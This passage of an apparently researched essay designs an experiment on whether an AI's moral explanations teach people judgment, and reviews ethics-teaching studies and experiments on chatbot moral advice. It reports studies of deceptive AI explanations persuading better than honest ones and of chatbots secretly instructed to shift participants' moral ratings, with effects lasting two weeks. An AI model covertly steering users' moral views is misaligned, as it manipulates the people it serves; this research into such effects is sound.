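| No help | Nothing |
| Verdict only | The lie was wrong. |
| Verdict with explanation | The lie was wrong, because it took from the patient decisions that only she could make. |
| Explanation without verdict | The lie took from the patient decisions that only she could make. |
| Verdict with empty reasons | The lie was wrong, because it is not how a doctor ought to treat a patient. |
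| Opposite view | The lie was permissible, because it spared the patient distress that could do her no good. |

The main result is the difference between two of these groups:

explanation effect = accuracy with verdict and explanation − accuracy with verdict only

Comparing the explanation group with people who had no help would mix the benefit of the explanations with the benefit of seeing the verdicts. Someone who reads 12 verdicts without explanations can learn how strict the AI is, and can often work out what the wrong acts have in common. Subtracting the verdict-only group's score from the explanation group's score leaves what the explanations added.

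The experiment still needs a group without help, because a lesson can make people perform worse. In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020) taught people to play a game equivalent to noughts and crosses, using rules that a program had learned. Simple rules helped, but when the rules were too complex to hold in mind and carry out, people did significantly worse than those who had learned by themselves. A moral explanation with five conditions and three exceptions could have the same effect. If the verdicts alone also confused people, researchers could detect the harm only by comparing with the group without help.

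The explanation without a verdict tests whether learners can draw a conclusion from a reason, which is one of Hills's six abilities. It may also teach more, since people seem to learn better in some other subjects when an adviser withholds the answer. Empty moral reasons, which are like the committee's remark about too many applications, control for reading time and for the reassurance of being given any reason.

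Giving one group explanations that argue for the opposite view controls for eloquence. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) is one reason to include this control. The experimenters should have outsiders rate both sets of explanations for clarity and style, then revise the explanations until the ratings match. If the genuine explanations raise accuracy by 5 points and the opposite ones lower it by 5, learners are probably following whoever writes well. If the opposite ones lower it by only 1, learners are probably weighing the reasons. It would be wrong to leave people with bad moral arguments for weeks, so the experimenters should tell this group the truth straight after the first test and leave them out of the retest.

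The experiment by Ai, Langer and colleagues is a useful model for choosing near and far cases. People learned how to choose the most informative test for finding a fault in an electrical circuit. They then faced new circuits, water pipes with a clog, and lists of numbers in which they had to find one number. The same strategy works for all three, since the best test always rules out about half of the remaining possibilities. In the moral experiment, learners would start with the doctor's case and then judge, in order, another doctor, the lawyer who let a deadline pass, and the parents who turned down a university place for their adult daughter.

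That experiment had less encouraging results. Language models wrote the explanations, and other language models rated them above explanations that had helped people in earlier studies. But the 144 participants included in the analysis did no better with them than with examples alone on any of the three kinds of problem. Short explanations by human experts seemed to help people who had started well, although the researchers found this only after dividing participants into smaller groups. Researchers testing moral explanations could decide in advance to compare learners who start well with those who start poorly, and to test a short version of the AI's explanations alongside the full one.

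The experiment includes a retest because a benefit can vanish quickly. *Confident Teacher, Confident Student?* (2024) reports that explanations considerably improved people's performance at classifying images while they worked with an AI, but led to no notable long-term transfer of knowledge. The retest must use new cases, or participants could repeat their earlier answers from memory.

Near cases will usually be easier than far ones, which makes raw gains hard to compare. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) deal with this problem by dividing a gain by the largest gain possible. For the teaching test, that would be:

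normalized gain = explanation effect ÷ (1 − accuracy with verdict only)

Suppose explanations raise accuracy from 90% to 92% on near cases and from 60% to 66% on far ones. The gain in percentage points is three times as large on far cases, but the explanations remove a smaller share of the errors there, 15% compared with 20% on near cases.

The experiment would need many people because the gains may be small. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes a study in which Warren and colleagues taught people to predict blood alcohol content, where the correct answer comes from an equation. On new data, people scored 59.0% with a control explanation, 61.4% with a causal one and 63.6% with one that described what would have changed the result. So the experiment should be planned around gains of perhaps 4 points. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, experimenters would need about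 130 people per group, or nearly 800 in six groups, for a 90% chance of detecting a 4-point gain. For an 8-point gain, 33 per group would be enough. If a study with 20 people per group found no effect, that would be only weak evidence that explanations don't help.

### Cases the AI gets wrong

Agreement with the AI differs from accuracy only if the held-out cases include some that the AI gets wrong by the independent standard. Those cases show who has only learned to predict the AI, because such people will repeat its mistakes.

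In an invented example, the AI judges 80 of 100 held-out cases correctly and 20 incorrectly. Each case has two possible verdicts. Imitators do well on the 80 and badly on the 20, because they reproduce many of the AI's mistakes. Understanders do slightly worse than imitators on the 80 but much better on the 20.

| Learners | Correct when the AI is right | Correct when the AI is wrong | Accuracy | Agreement rate |
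|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitators | 85% | 30% | 74% | 82% |
| Understanders | 80% | 65% | 77% | 71% |
| Untaught people | 60% | 60% | 60% | 56% |

Imitators give the correct verdict on 68 of the 80 cases the AI gets right and 6 of the 20 it gets wrong, so their accuracy is 74%. They agree with the AI on the same 68 cases and on the 14 where they repeat its mistake, so their agreement rate is 82%. Understanders are correct on 64 of the 80 and 13 of the 20, so their accuracy is 77%. They agree with the AI on 64 and 7, so their agreement rate is 71%. Untaught people are correct on 48 and 12, and agree with the AI on 48 and 8, so their accuracy is 60% and their agreement rate is 56%.

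The imitators score 11 points higher than the understanders on agreement with the AI but 3 points lower on accuracy, so an experimenter who measured only agreement would rank the imitators first. If people who read only verdicts became imitators and people who also read explanations became understanders, the explanation effect would be positive even though the explanations reduced agreement with the AI.

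The 3-point lead is small because only a fifth of the cases distinguish the two groups well. If the AI were right on half the cases and wrong on the other half, understanders would score 72.5%, untaught people 60% and imitators 57.5%, so the imitators would look worse than people who had learned nothing. Pruthi and colleagues used a similar balance in their study with people. Their model classified 93.5% of film reviews correctly, so they chose test reviews, half of which it had misclassified, to stop participants from simply judging the reviews themselves. Moral experimenters should balance the 40 held-out cases in the same way, then report accuracy separately for cases the AI gets right and wrong. They can still calculate what the overall score would be at the AI's normal error rate.

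Finding enough of the AI's mistakes may be difficult. If it errs on 2% of settled cases, experimenters would need about 2,000 cases to find 40 mistakes. They should put each case to the AI several times and keep only those it consistently gets wrong, because people can't learn to imitate random mistakes. They should also avoid disputed cases, where a panel that disagrees with the AI may be wrong. If the AI makes too few mistakes on settled cases, experimenters could run a second version of the experiment with an AI deliberately given a known flaw, such as excusing any lie told out of kindness. That would show whether their cases can detect imitation, but it would not test the original AI.

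Learners can sometimes avoid an AI's mistakes by applying its stated principles more consistently than it does. Mayne and colleagues describe a dilemma in which a car will kill four men if it continues and four women if it swerves. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. With the sexes reversed, it chose to swerve. A learner who accepted the stated principle would continue both times. Disagreeing with the AI on the second case would lower her agreement rate, even though she was more consistent than the AI.

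This may be a common problem with moral explanations. Mayne and colleagues tested how well explanations from 18 models helped other models predict the original models' answers to slightly altered questions. The normalized gain was 42.8% for questions about diabetes, but only 6.0% for moral dilemmas about cars, the lowest of the seven subjects. An AI's stated reasons could still be good and improve a learner's judgment, even if they are not the reasons behind its verdicts.

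### Why deference has to be a baseline

The example above leaves out the simplest strategy, which is to look up the AI's verdict on every held-out case and copy it. Someone who did this would agree with the AI 100% of the time and be right 80% of the time, compared with 77% for the understanders. An experiment that let participants consult the AI during the test could therefore show a large improvement even if they had learned nothing.

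Something like this may explain an influential result. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues found that people working with a language model answered difficult questions better than the people or the model could alone, and suggested that questioning the model had helped. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the conversations. On a test of factual knowledge, people who reached the right answer had sent the model 4.5 messages on average, compared with 5.6 for people who got it wrong, and those who sent none did best. Recchia and colleagues suspect that many participants answered for themselves when they knew the answer and deferred to the model when they didn't. Harder questions probably also led to longer conversations, so the evidence is only suggestive.

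A person could outscore the model by copying its answers only on questions she knows little about. Suppose she faces 100 questions. She knows enough about 40 to get 38 right, and she guesses on the other 60 and gets 30 right, so she scores 68 on her own. The model gets 35 of the first 40 right and 45 of the other 60, so it scores 80. If she answers the 40 herself and copies the model on the rest, she scores 83 without assessing any of its arguments. As models improve, there will be fewer questions on which she knows better, and she will have no way to notice the model's mistakes on the others.

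Recchia and colleagues then ran their own experiment, in which 106 people answered 48 questions about law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. They saw GPT-4's answer to each question, knowing that it was usually but not always correct, and spent about 20 minutes on online research. Half of them also received research suggestions from GPT-4. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time, the people with suggestions 73% and the others 74%, so neither group did better than it would have by copying GPT-4. Participants also became more confident in GPT-4's answer after the research, even when it was wrong. One reasoned that nothing they had found specifically disputed the AI's answer, so the AI must be correct.

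In the teaching test, the score for pure copying is the AI's own accuracy on the held-out cases, so measuring it requires no extra participants. If people can consult the AI during the test, they must beat that score before anyone can credit them with judgment. If they judge alone, a lower score doesn't mean the teaching failed, since the people in the example who understand also score lower than the AI. It does mean they would have reached more correct verdicts by deferring to the AI, but whether they should have deferred is a separate question.

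Taking the AI away prevents this kind of copying, but learners can still copy from the taught cases. In the study by Im and colleagues, 39% of the people who had explanations only during training mentioned matching new items to similar ones they had studied. Someone learning from moral cases might likewise judge a new doctor by recalling the verdict on an earlier one. That verdict could be wrong for the new case if, for example, the new patient asked not to know her prognosis and the earlier patient never had the choice. If half of the near cases have the opposite verdict from the taught case they most resemble, experimenters know in advance that copying the nearest case will score only 50% on them.

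People tend to look for support for an answer once they have seen it, so the timing of the AI's verdict also matters. Participants in the groups that receive verdicts could write down their own verdict on each taught case before reading the AI's. The experimenters would then know who had changed their minds and who had agreed from the start.

### Further checks on understanding

Verdicts alone may miss some of what learners have understood. Arora and colleagues found this when they asked participants to edit hotel reviews to make the model less sure of its answer. Participants who had studied lists of the words most typical of genuine and fake reviews were no better than others at predicting the model. But their edits reversed its answer on 31.6% of test reviews, compared with 12.4% for people without explanations. The moral experiment could similarly ask learners to make the smallest change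 to a case that would reverse the right verdict. In the financial adviser's case, a learner might add that the client had asked him never to mention charges. If she changes the charge to £5 instead, she has probably understood the case as one about money.

Experimenters could also ask learners to explain their judgments in their own words, but people who explain better may not judge better. In the study by Im and colleagues, the main difference between two models was that one mistook cars for buses and trains. Of the people who had seen the oracle explanation, 41.7% mentioned this, compared with 16.7% of those without explanations, yet their choices between the models were not reliably better. People like Sliwa's Julie, by contrast, judge well but explain badly. The experimenters should therefore report explanation scores separately from accuracy, and the markers should not know which group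 a learner was in.

Learners could also look for planted errors. After the test, they would read ten explanations of new cases, five sound and five with a mistake. A flawed one might read: "The husband wronged his wife by planning a surprise party, because he took from her a decision that only she could make." A learner who has only picked up the AI's wording is likely to accept it. To avoid rewarding general suspicion, the score should be the share of flawed explanations rejected minus the share of sound ones rejected. A learner who rejects four of the five flawed explanations and one of the five sound ones scores 0.6, and one who rejects all ten scores 0.

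In the most demanding check, the learner teaches someone who has had no contact with the AI, and that person then judges held-out cases. The learner should have no notes and should have to invent her own examples, since otherwise she could repeat the AI's text from memory. If the other person improves, the learner probably gained more than an intuition for the AI's verdicts. If the other person doesn't improve, the learner may just be a poor teacher, like the best players in *Tips From the Top*.

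### What each hypothesis predicts

The pattern of results across several measures can separate the ways an AI's explanations might affect learners, though no single measure can separate them all. The table compares the explanation group with the verdict-only group.

| What the explanations did | Near cases | Far cases | Cases the AI gets wrong | Further sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helped learners understand the reasons | Better | Better | Better | They spot planted errors, and the gain lasts |
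| Taught them a slogan or surface cue | Better | No better | No better or worse | They accept flawed explanations in familiar words |
| Taught them to predict the AI | Better | Better | Worse | Agreement rises more than accuracy |
| Persuaded them by eloquence | Better | Perhaps better | Worse | The opposite view does as much harm as the genuine one does good |
| Made them think harder | Better | Better | Better | Empty reasons help just as much |
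| Encouraged them to defer | No better | No better | No better | They do well only while they can consult the AI |

The predictions for cases the AI gets wrong depend on it usually having good reasons and misapplying them. If it is wrong because its principle is wrong, a learner who follows the principle will make the same mistakes as one who imitates the AI's verdicts. The experimenters can tell the two learners apart by how they explain their judgments, but the AI should fail the test whichever kind of learner it produces.

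A real group will probably contain both imitators and understanders, which its average score can hide. If half the learners are of each kind, the group will get 47.5% right on the cases the AI gets wrong, the same as if everyone had half understood. Individual scores can distinguish these possibilities if there are enough such cases. With 20 cases, understanders in the example would average 13 correct answers and imitators 6, and a cut-off of 10 would classify about 95% of each correctly. With 4 cases, the averages would be 2.6 and 1.2, and a cut-off would misclassify many learners.

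## What ethics teaching by people has achieved

Researchers have measured the effects of ethics teaching by people for decades. Their results give some idea of how much an AI's explanations might improve people's judgment. They also show how hard it is to tell whether students who change their minds have understood anything.

### What the Defining Issues Test measures

Many of these studies use the Defining Issues Test, which psychologists developed from Lawrence Kohlberg's theory that moral reasoning matures in stages. The current version describes five dilemmas. In one, a father considers stealing food for his starving family from a rich man who is hoarding it. Respondents say that he should take the food, that he shouldn't, or that they can't decide. They also rate and rank 12 issues by their importance to the dilemma, according to *Regression of Moral Reasoning during Medical Education*.

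The issues represent three ways of thinking. To invent some examples, a respondent might ask whether the father's neighbours would think badly of him (personal interest), whether he would be breaking a law that everyone relies on (maintaining norms), or whether people must still respect property rights that leave them to starve. Kohlberg's followers call the last kind postconventional, because it appeals to ideals and basic rights that laws should respect. The original score, P, is the share of her selected issues that are postconventional. A newer score, N2, also goes up when she rates personal-interest issues lower than postconventional ones. Neither score depends on whether she would let the father steal.

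The test therefore resembles a checklist of what learners notice, except that respondents choose issues from a list instead of finding their own. According to the University of Alabama's *About the DIT*, the designers did this deliberately, because people often can't explain the thinking behind their decisions. Someone like Sliwa's Julie might do well on it, but so could an imitator who recognizes phrases from class. The test includes some lofty but meaningless statements to catch respondents who pick whatever sounds impressive, though these won't catch a student who has learned in an ethics course which impressive phrases philosophers really use.

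Another complaint is that the test rewards a liberal outlook. Political scientists and philosophers scored so high in early studies that the psychologist James Rest used them to set the top of the scale. One experimental index, Humanitarian/Liberalism, counts how often a respondent's verdicts match that group's. The University of Alabama reports correlations of 0.40 to 0.65 between test scores and political attitudes, but maintains that politics and verbal ability don't fully explain the scores. *Conceptualizing and measuring social and emotional learning* (2020) pooled 43 studies and found a relationship of only −0.06 with political orientation, compared with 0.24 for academic achievement.

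These figures may differ because opinions on particular issues, such as the rights of people accused of crimes, overlap more with the test's content than a general left or right position does. Even so, a course could probably raise some students' scores by changing their politics or vocabulary, without making them better judges.

### How large the gains are

Schlaefli, Rest and Thoma (1985), in *Does Moral Education Improve Moral Judgment?*, pooled 55 studies that used the test to evaluate teaching. The programmes lasted from a few hours to a year. Group discussions of moral dilemmas and programmes aimed at psychological development both produced modest gains. The researchers do not single out a gain from the third type, courses in social studies and the humanities. Programmes of about 3 to 12 weeks worked best, and adults aged 24 and over gained more than younger people.

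The University of Alabama gives figures from a review of over 50 such studies, probably the same one. Scores rose by 0.40 of a standard deviation after dilemma discussions and by 0.09 in comparison groups, perhaps because people do slightly better when they retake a test. The difference of 0.31 would move an average student to about the 62nd percentile. If an AI's explanations also improved accuracy on held-out cases by 0.31 of a standard deviation, and individual scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, the gain would be about 3 points. Detecting that gain reliably would take about 220 people per group, versus 130 for a 4-point gain.

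Other reviews suggest gains of a similar size. Brown, McGrath and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of Character Education Programs*, found an average effect of 0.24 across 214 studies. Single sessions had larger effects than average, which is hard to reconcile with the 1985 finding that several weeks are best. Watts and colleagues (2017) reviewed ethics instruction in the sciences and found average gains of 0.78 for knowledge, 0.39 for moral reasoning and 0.25 for moral judgment. So students learned ethical rules and concepts much more easily than they learned to judge. An experimenter who quizzed learners on what an AI had told them would probably find a large gain, but it would be weak evidence that their judgment had improved.

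Some of these gains may come from weak study designs. *Effectiveness of moral developmental interventions for youth engaged in delinquent behavior* (Heynen, Hoogsteder and colleagues, 2025) pooled 11 studies of programmes meant to improve young offenders' moral judgment and found an average effect of 0.39. The effect was 0.49 in the eight studies without random assignment and 0.03 in the three with it. With so few studies, chance could explain the difference, but without random assignment, the taught group may already have been more ready to change.

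Heynen and colleagues also provide a little evidence that the programmes taught offenders more than how to recognize good-sounding reasons. The effect was 0.47 when offenders had to produce their own answers and 0.32 when they responded to written statements. If they had only learned to recognize good-sounding reasons, the effect should have been larger for written statements. This difference isn't statistically reliable either.

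The dilemmas in the Defining Issues Test are new to students if the course has not discussed them, so a higher score can be a sign of transfer. ASCD's *Synthesis of Research in Search of Effective Character Education* describes Kohlberg's method as one in which the teacher guides students' reasoning without moralizing, so a higher score need not reflect a shift towards the teacher's verdicts. But students can still work out which kinds of reason the teacher thinks are advanced. *Online dilemma discussions as a method of enhancing moral reasoning* concludes that small-group discussion may not be enough, and recommends exposing students to the thinking that scores higher on the test. After such a course, students could score higher because they understand those reasons or because they know to pick them.

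### What students bought after a class on meat

The programmes for young offenders were supposed to reduce crime, but their average effect on reoffending was 0.03, close to zero. Only two of the 20 studies that Heynen and colleagues found measured both judgment and reoffending, so the averages for the two outcomes mostly describe different programmes. Offending also has many causes besides bad moral judgment, including trauma and poor impulse control. A young man may judge correctly that a burglary is wrong and commit it anyway, so the reoffending result doesn't show that the programmes failed to improve judgment.

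Teaching can change what people do in other areas. *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2020) reports an experiment with 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes at the University of California, Riverside. For one week, about half the discussion groups covered the ethics of eating meat and the others covered charitable giving. The meat groups read an article by the philosopher James Rachels arguing that enjoying the taste of meat doesn't justify the suffering of factory-farmed animals, then discussed it for 50 minutes. They could also watch an 11-minute video at home. About a week later, 43% of students in the meat groups agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% in the charity groups.

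The researchers also obtained campus restaurant receipts for 495 of the students. They focused on purchases of at least $4.99 to leave out most snacks and drinks. Before the class, 52% of these purchases contained meat in both groups. Afterwards, the figure was 45% in the meat groups and still 52% in the charity groups. The change lasted at least several weeks and came from many students buying a little less meat. Only one student appeared to have become vegetarian. A separate check using $10 restaurant vouchers found no effect, but only a third of students used them.

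Schwitzgebel and colleagues chose meat as their topic partly because most philosophers who write about it agree that typical North Americans would do better to eat less factory-farmed meat. That agreement is a weak substitute for a known correct answer, since many careful people outside philosophy disagree.

Both the opinions and the purchases concerned the topic of the lesson. The groups did not differ on the questionnaire's items about casual sex and illegal music downloads, but Rachels's argument does not bear on either. A better test would use a new case to which his reason also applies, such as buying a puppy from a breeder who keeps dogs in cramped cages. A student who understood the argument should object to that, while one who had only become uneasy about hamburgers might not.

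A lesson can also have the opposite of its intended effect. The charity groups had read an article by Singer arguing that it is wrong to spend money on luxuries when that money could save a life. Afterwards, they were less likely than the meat groups to say that they planned to avoid spending large sums on luxuries. They may have resented the lesson or realized how much they would have to give up.

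### Whether argument or social influence did the work

Of the three researchers, Cokelet and Singer expected students to buy less meat. Schwitzgebel expected no effect, because his earlier research had found that philosophy professors condemn eating meat more often than other professors but report eating about as much of it.

In Scientific American's *Ethics Lesson May Hold outside the Classroom*, Schwitzgebel suspects that social influence mattered most, followed by the video's emotional effect, and that argument mattered least. His co-authors think reason may have played a bigger role. It supports his view that all the teaching assistants who led the meat discussions were vegetarians, and some told their students so. Students' opinions about meat also correlated only weakly (−0.13) with how much of it they bought. That correlation would probably have been stronger if the argument had changed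 purchases by changing beliefs.

*Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2023) tested some of these explanations with 730 students. Everyone read Rachels and discussed his argument, but only half the groups watched the video, which included footage from factory farms. This time most of the teaching assistants ate meat. At the end of the class, students could anonymously pledge to avoid factory-farmed meat for 24 hours. The researchers had receipts for 113 of the students and for 226 others who had not taken the classes.

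| Measure | With video | Without video | Not in the classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical | 35% before, 51% after | 37% before, 56% after | Not asked |
| Took the pledge | 36% | 41% | Not asked |
| All purchases that contained meat | 30% before, 21% after | 30% before, 25% after | 31% before, 30% after |
| Purchases of at least $4.99 that contained meat | 51% before, 37% after | 50% before, 47% after | 52% before, 53% after |

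The video made no detectable difference to opinions or pledges. Meat purchases fell further among students who saw it, but there were too few receipts to tell whether the video was the reason. Purchases fell about as much among students whose teaching assistants ate meat (from 28% to 23%) as among those with vegetarian teaching assistants (from 30% to 23%). So students don't seem to need a vegetarian teacher or upsetting footage to change what they buy, which makes it more plausible that the argument had some effect.

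But students could still have influenced one another. The share who pledged ranged from 5% in one discussion group to 79% in another. One teaching assistant reported that a student had stood up and announced that they would pledge, which seemed to encourage others. Teachers may have had some influence too. Among students whose teaching assistants revealed what they ate, 31% pledged when the assistant was vegetarian and 20% when the assistant ate meat.

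Neither experiment could separate understanding from persuasion. Students discussed both sides, but everyone who studied meat read Rachels's article against eating it, and no group read an equally well-written defence to control for eloquence. A group that read Rachels alone at home would also have helped to separate the effect of the argument from the influence of classmates.

The effect may not last, either. Schwitzgebel and colleagues describe an experiment by Jalil, Tasoff and Bustamante (2020), who taught economics students about the effects of meat on the climate and on health. Meat fell from about 58% to 54% of the students' purchases, then returned to roughly its old level by the end of the academic year. The psychologist Nina Strohminger, who had no part in these studies, told Scientific American that another nudge might reverse such a change.

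### Learning a rule that has no reason behind it

People can also learn to give consistent verdicts that have no reason behind them. In *Moral decision-making 'on the fly'* (2025), 130 participants imagined that kidnappers would kill one of two groups of strangers and let them choose which group to save. The screen showed each group as a die with figures inside its spots. Both dice held the same number of people, but one had fewer spots with more people in each. Without giving a reason, the computer told some participants that they were "correct" whenever they saved the group with fewer spots, and told others the same whenever they saved the group with more spots.

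After 30 choices with this feedback, participants made 20 new choices without it and followed their rule about as consistently as before. Those who had learned to choose fewer spots did so 94% of the time with feedback and 97% without. All the new choices came from the same kidnapping story, so this was near transfer. People taught by an AI could do equally well on near cases after learning an equally meaningless rule.

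In a second experiment, with 240 participants, one group in each new choice contained more people than the other. Participants now mostly saved the larger group, even when their rule favoured the smaller one. *Moral decision-making 'on the fly'* treats this as evidence that people use moral rules flexibly. But learning a rule still made people less likely to save the larger group when the rule favoured the smaller one. When the larger group was on the die with fewer spots, people who had received no feedback saved it 89% of the time, while people who had learned to choose more spots, through thirty rounds of feedback, saved it 66% of the time.

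Some participants may have tried to guess what the experimenters wanted, and would have chosen differently if real lives had been at stake.

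## How moral advice from AI changes people's judgments

The participants in the kidnapping experiment picked up a rule from a computer that never gave them a reason. Chatbots usually give reasons. Two research groups tested whether those reasons are what change people's minds by giving some people a recommendation without an argument. In both studies, the recommendation alone changed people's answers about as much as one with an argument.

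### Advice with and without reasons

In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) asked 1,269 people about the footbridge dilemma, in which pushing a stranger off a bridge would stop a trolley from killing five others. Each person first read advice either to push the stranger or not to. Some people read the advice with ChatGPT's argument for it, while others read it with the argument deleted. The researchers told some people that the advice came from ChatGPT and others that it came from a moral advisor, although ChatGPT had written all of it.

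| Supposed source | Argument included | Thought pushing was right, after advice to push | Thought pushing was right, after advice not to push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral advisor | Yes | 75% | 18% |
| Moral advisor | No | 78% | 19% |
| ChatGPT | Yes | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT | No | 77% | 23% |

The advice had a very large effect, whoever people thought had written it, but including an argument made no detectable difference. When ChatGPT was named as the source, the judgments of people given advice for pushing and people given advice against it differed by 43 percentage points if the advice included an argument, and by 54 points if it didn't.

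People rated ChatGPT's advice as more plausible when it came with an argument (3.95 on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 3.29 without one). Krügel and colleagues suspect that many people took the advice because it relieved them of a painful choice, and only afterwards persuaded themselves that it was plausible. Among people who followed reasoned advice, those who thought it came from ChatGPT rated it as more plausible than those who thought the same advice came from a moral advisor (4.31 compared with 3.79). They may have rated it higher to make up for ChatGPT's lack of moral authority. The published version, *Justification optional*, is more tentative about people using advice to escape the dilemma.

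The experiment resembles the main comparison in the teaching test, between people who read a verdict with an explanation and people who read only the verdict. But it measured whether people agreed with the advice on the same case the advice discussed. An argument also has little to add in that case, because anyone who reads the footbridge story can see that five lives are at stake and that pushing a man to his death is horrible.

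Reasons may matter more in everyday choices. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) includes a dilemma about a man who has agreed to sell his old laptop to his uncle for $200, then finds that he could get $300 online. In the first of three studies, 189 British participants read advice on six such dilemmas. Some participants always received selfish advice and the others always received altruistic advice, and the two groups' judgments ended up about 13 points apart on a 100-point scale. Half the participants thought the advice came from ChatGPT, and half thought it came from Frederick Shields, an invented philosopher with a PhD. They rated Shields as more reliable but didn't follow his advice any more closely.

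In the second study, 490 people first tried out a chatbot called AdviceAI, which the researchers had instructed to be either useful or useless. When one participant asked about teammates who weren't doing their share of the work, the useless version recommended daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plant. Participants rated its advice 71 points lower than the useful version's. Both versions then appeared to give the same advice about a dilemma that participants had already judged, and the useless version's record made no detectable difference to how far participants changed their judgments. They took its advice despite knowing its poor record, even though they had no answer key to check the advice against.

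The third study used only selfish advice and varied the reasons for it. One group of the 663 participants read that the extra $100 could pay for future upgrades and that the uncle would probably understand. A second group read a bare recommendation, padded with a neutral summary of the dilemma to make it equally long. A third read absurd reasons, for instance that laptops can become sentient and might feel underappreciated if sold for only $200. The bare recommendation moved people 6.9 points towards the selfish option, and the absurd reasons moved them 6.9 points away from it. The researchers had not predicted that bad reasons would push people away from the advice, so another study should test this before anyone relies on it.

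The good reasons did not reliably persuade people more than the bare recommendation did, although people who read them were more likely to say the advice had made them rethink. Landes and colleagues conclude that people mostly defer to a chatbot's advice if it "seems good enough", and resist only when something is obviously wrong with it.

This goes a little beyond the evidence. Judging by the published averages, good reasons moved people by about 10 points, compared with 7 for the bare recommendation. The researchers designed the study to detect a difference of a quarter of a standard deviation, which is 8 or 9 points on this scale, so it could easily have missed a benefit of 3 points. A recommendation without reasons may also prompt people to think. Someone told only to take the $300 might look for the reason and find it himself rather than defer to the advice.

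The "good" reasons were also weak reasons for breaking a promise to an uncle, though they were respectable ones for wanting $100. If careful people agree that the man should keep his promise, this is a settled case and the advice made participants less accurate. An AI that judged better than people would offer reasons they had missed, and neither research group tested such reasons.

Reasons could help people learn even if they add nothing to persuasion. Suppose two people come to agree with an AI about the doctor's lie, one after reading only the verdict and the other after also reading the reason. Only the second would have anything to apply to the lawyer's case. So these experiments show that agreement on a taught case is a nearly useless measure of how good the explanation was, not that explanations fail to teach.

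### Chatbots that argue against whatever people think

If people accept any advice that seems good enough, a chatbot should be able to change their judgments in either direction. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026) asked 130 people in Japan to judge the footbridge dilemma and the switch dilemma, in which they could pull a switch to divert the trolley towards one person instead of five. Participants then watched a recording of ChatGPT arguing against their decision, read the argument aloud, and judged again. Of the participants, 32% reversed their verdict in the switch dilemma and 37% did in the footbridge dilemma.

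Reversals were somewhat more common among the 74 participants aged 65 or over (39% and 41%) than among the 56 aged 19 to 28 (23% and 32%), though the difference could be due to chance. Older participants who reversed their verdict on the footbridge scored lower on nine of ten cognitive tests than those who didn't. But 84% of the younger participants had used a language model before, compared with 12% of the older ones, so novelty may explain part of any age difference. People who had found the decision difficult were more likely to change their minds, while general trust in AI made no detectable difference. The study had no group that read a person's counterarguments or answered twice without reading any, so it can't show how many reversals the AI caused.

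An adviser that can persuade people toward either the right or the wrong verdict can make their judgments less accurate. Suppose 75 out of 100 people judge a settled case correctly, and a chatbot argues against each person's verdict. If a third of the people on each side switch, 25 give up the correct verdict and about 8 adopt it, which leaves 58 correct. All 33 people who switched might say that the chatbot had made them think, even though most of them had switched to the wrong verdict.

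*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports that talking with a chatbot changed people's moral judgments for at least two weeks. The researchers asked 53 people in Hong Kong to rate how immoral eight acts were, from 1 to 9. One was a teacher hitting a pupil's hand with a ruler for falling asleep in class. After rating four of the acts, participants spent five minutes discussing each one with a chatbot secretly instructed to argue that the act was less bad if they had rated it above 5, and worse if they had rated it below 5. After rating the other four, they chatted with a different bot about neutral topics, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs.

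| What the chatbot did | Before | Just after | About two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for a stricter view (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Argued for a more lenient view (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Discussed something else (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The chatbot always argued towards the middle of the scale, and unusually high or low ratings tend to be followed by more ordinary ones, so chance could produce some of this pattern. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses rule out this explanation. Participants rated both chatbots as about equally convincing, so the researchers also infer that participants didn't notice the persuasion, but this evidence is only indirect.

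The direction of the chatbot's argument depended only on the participant's first rating, not on the act. It told someone who gave the teacher a 4 that hitting the pupil was worse than they thought, and someone who gave him a 6 that it was not so bad, so it can have corrected at most one of them. When the chatbot argued for leniency, people judged the acts less immoral, but the punishment they recommended didn't reliably change. Because participants rated the same eight acts each time, the study can't show whether anyone would have judged a new act differently.

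### Opposite principles, equally lasting

Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, come closer to testing whether AI teaches people moral judgment. They built two chatbots on GPT-4o. One reasoned from moral rules, such as the rule against harming an innocent person, and the other from the total good or harm an act would cause. To measure how the chatbots changed people, they used process dissociation, which measures a person's rule-based and outcome-based leanings separately.

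The method uses pairs of dilemmas about similar harmful acts. To invent a pair, suppose a police officer considers breaking a man's finger to make him reveal where he has hidden something. In one version he has hidden a bomb that will kill a hundred people. In the other he has hidden a stolen bicycle. Rules against causing injury condemn both acts. Someone who looks only at outcomes would accept the first but reject the second, since a broken finger is worse than a lost bicycle. Call the first kind of act a useful harm and the second a pointless one. If R is the share of each kind that a person rejects, her two leanings are:

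outcome-based leaning U = R(pointless) − R(useful)

rule-based leaning D = R(useful) ÷ (1 − U)

U measures how much more often a person rejects a harm when it does no good than when it does some good. D estimates how often the person rejects harm when outcomes don't settle their answer. Someone who rejects 7 of 10 pointless harms and 3 of 10 useful ones has a U of 0.4 and a D of 0.5. Someone who rejects 4 of 10 pointless harms and 3 of 10 useful ones has a U of 0.1 and a D of 0.33. A test made up only of useful harms would treat these two people as equally concerned with outcomes, even though the second has a lower U and minds harm less.

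In the first experiment, 124 people working alone judged 20 dilemmas, ten of each kind. A week later they discussed all 20 with one of the chatbots and judged each again. Two weeks after that, they judged the same 20 alone. The table shows their average leanings on a scale where one unit is roughly a standard deviation.
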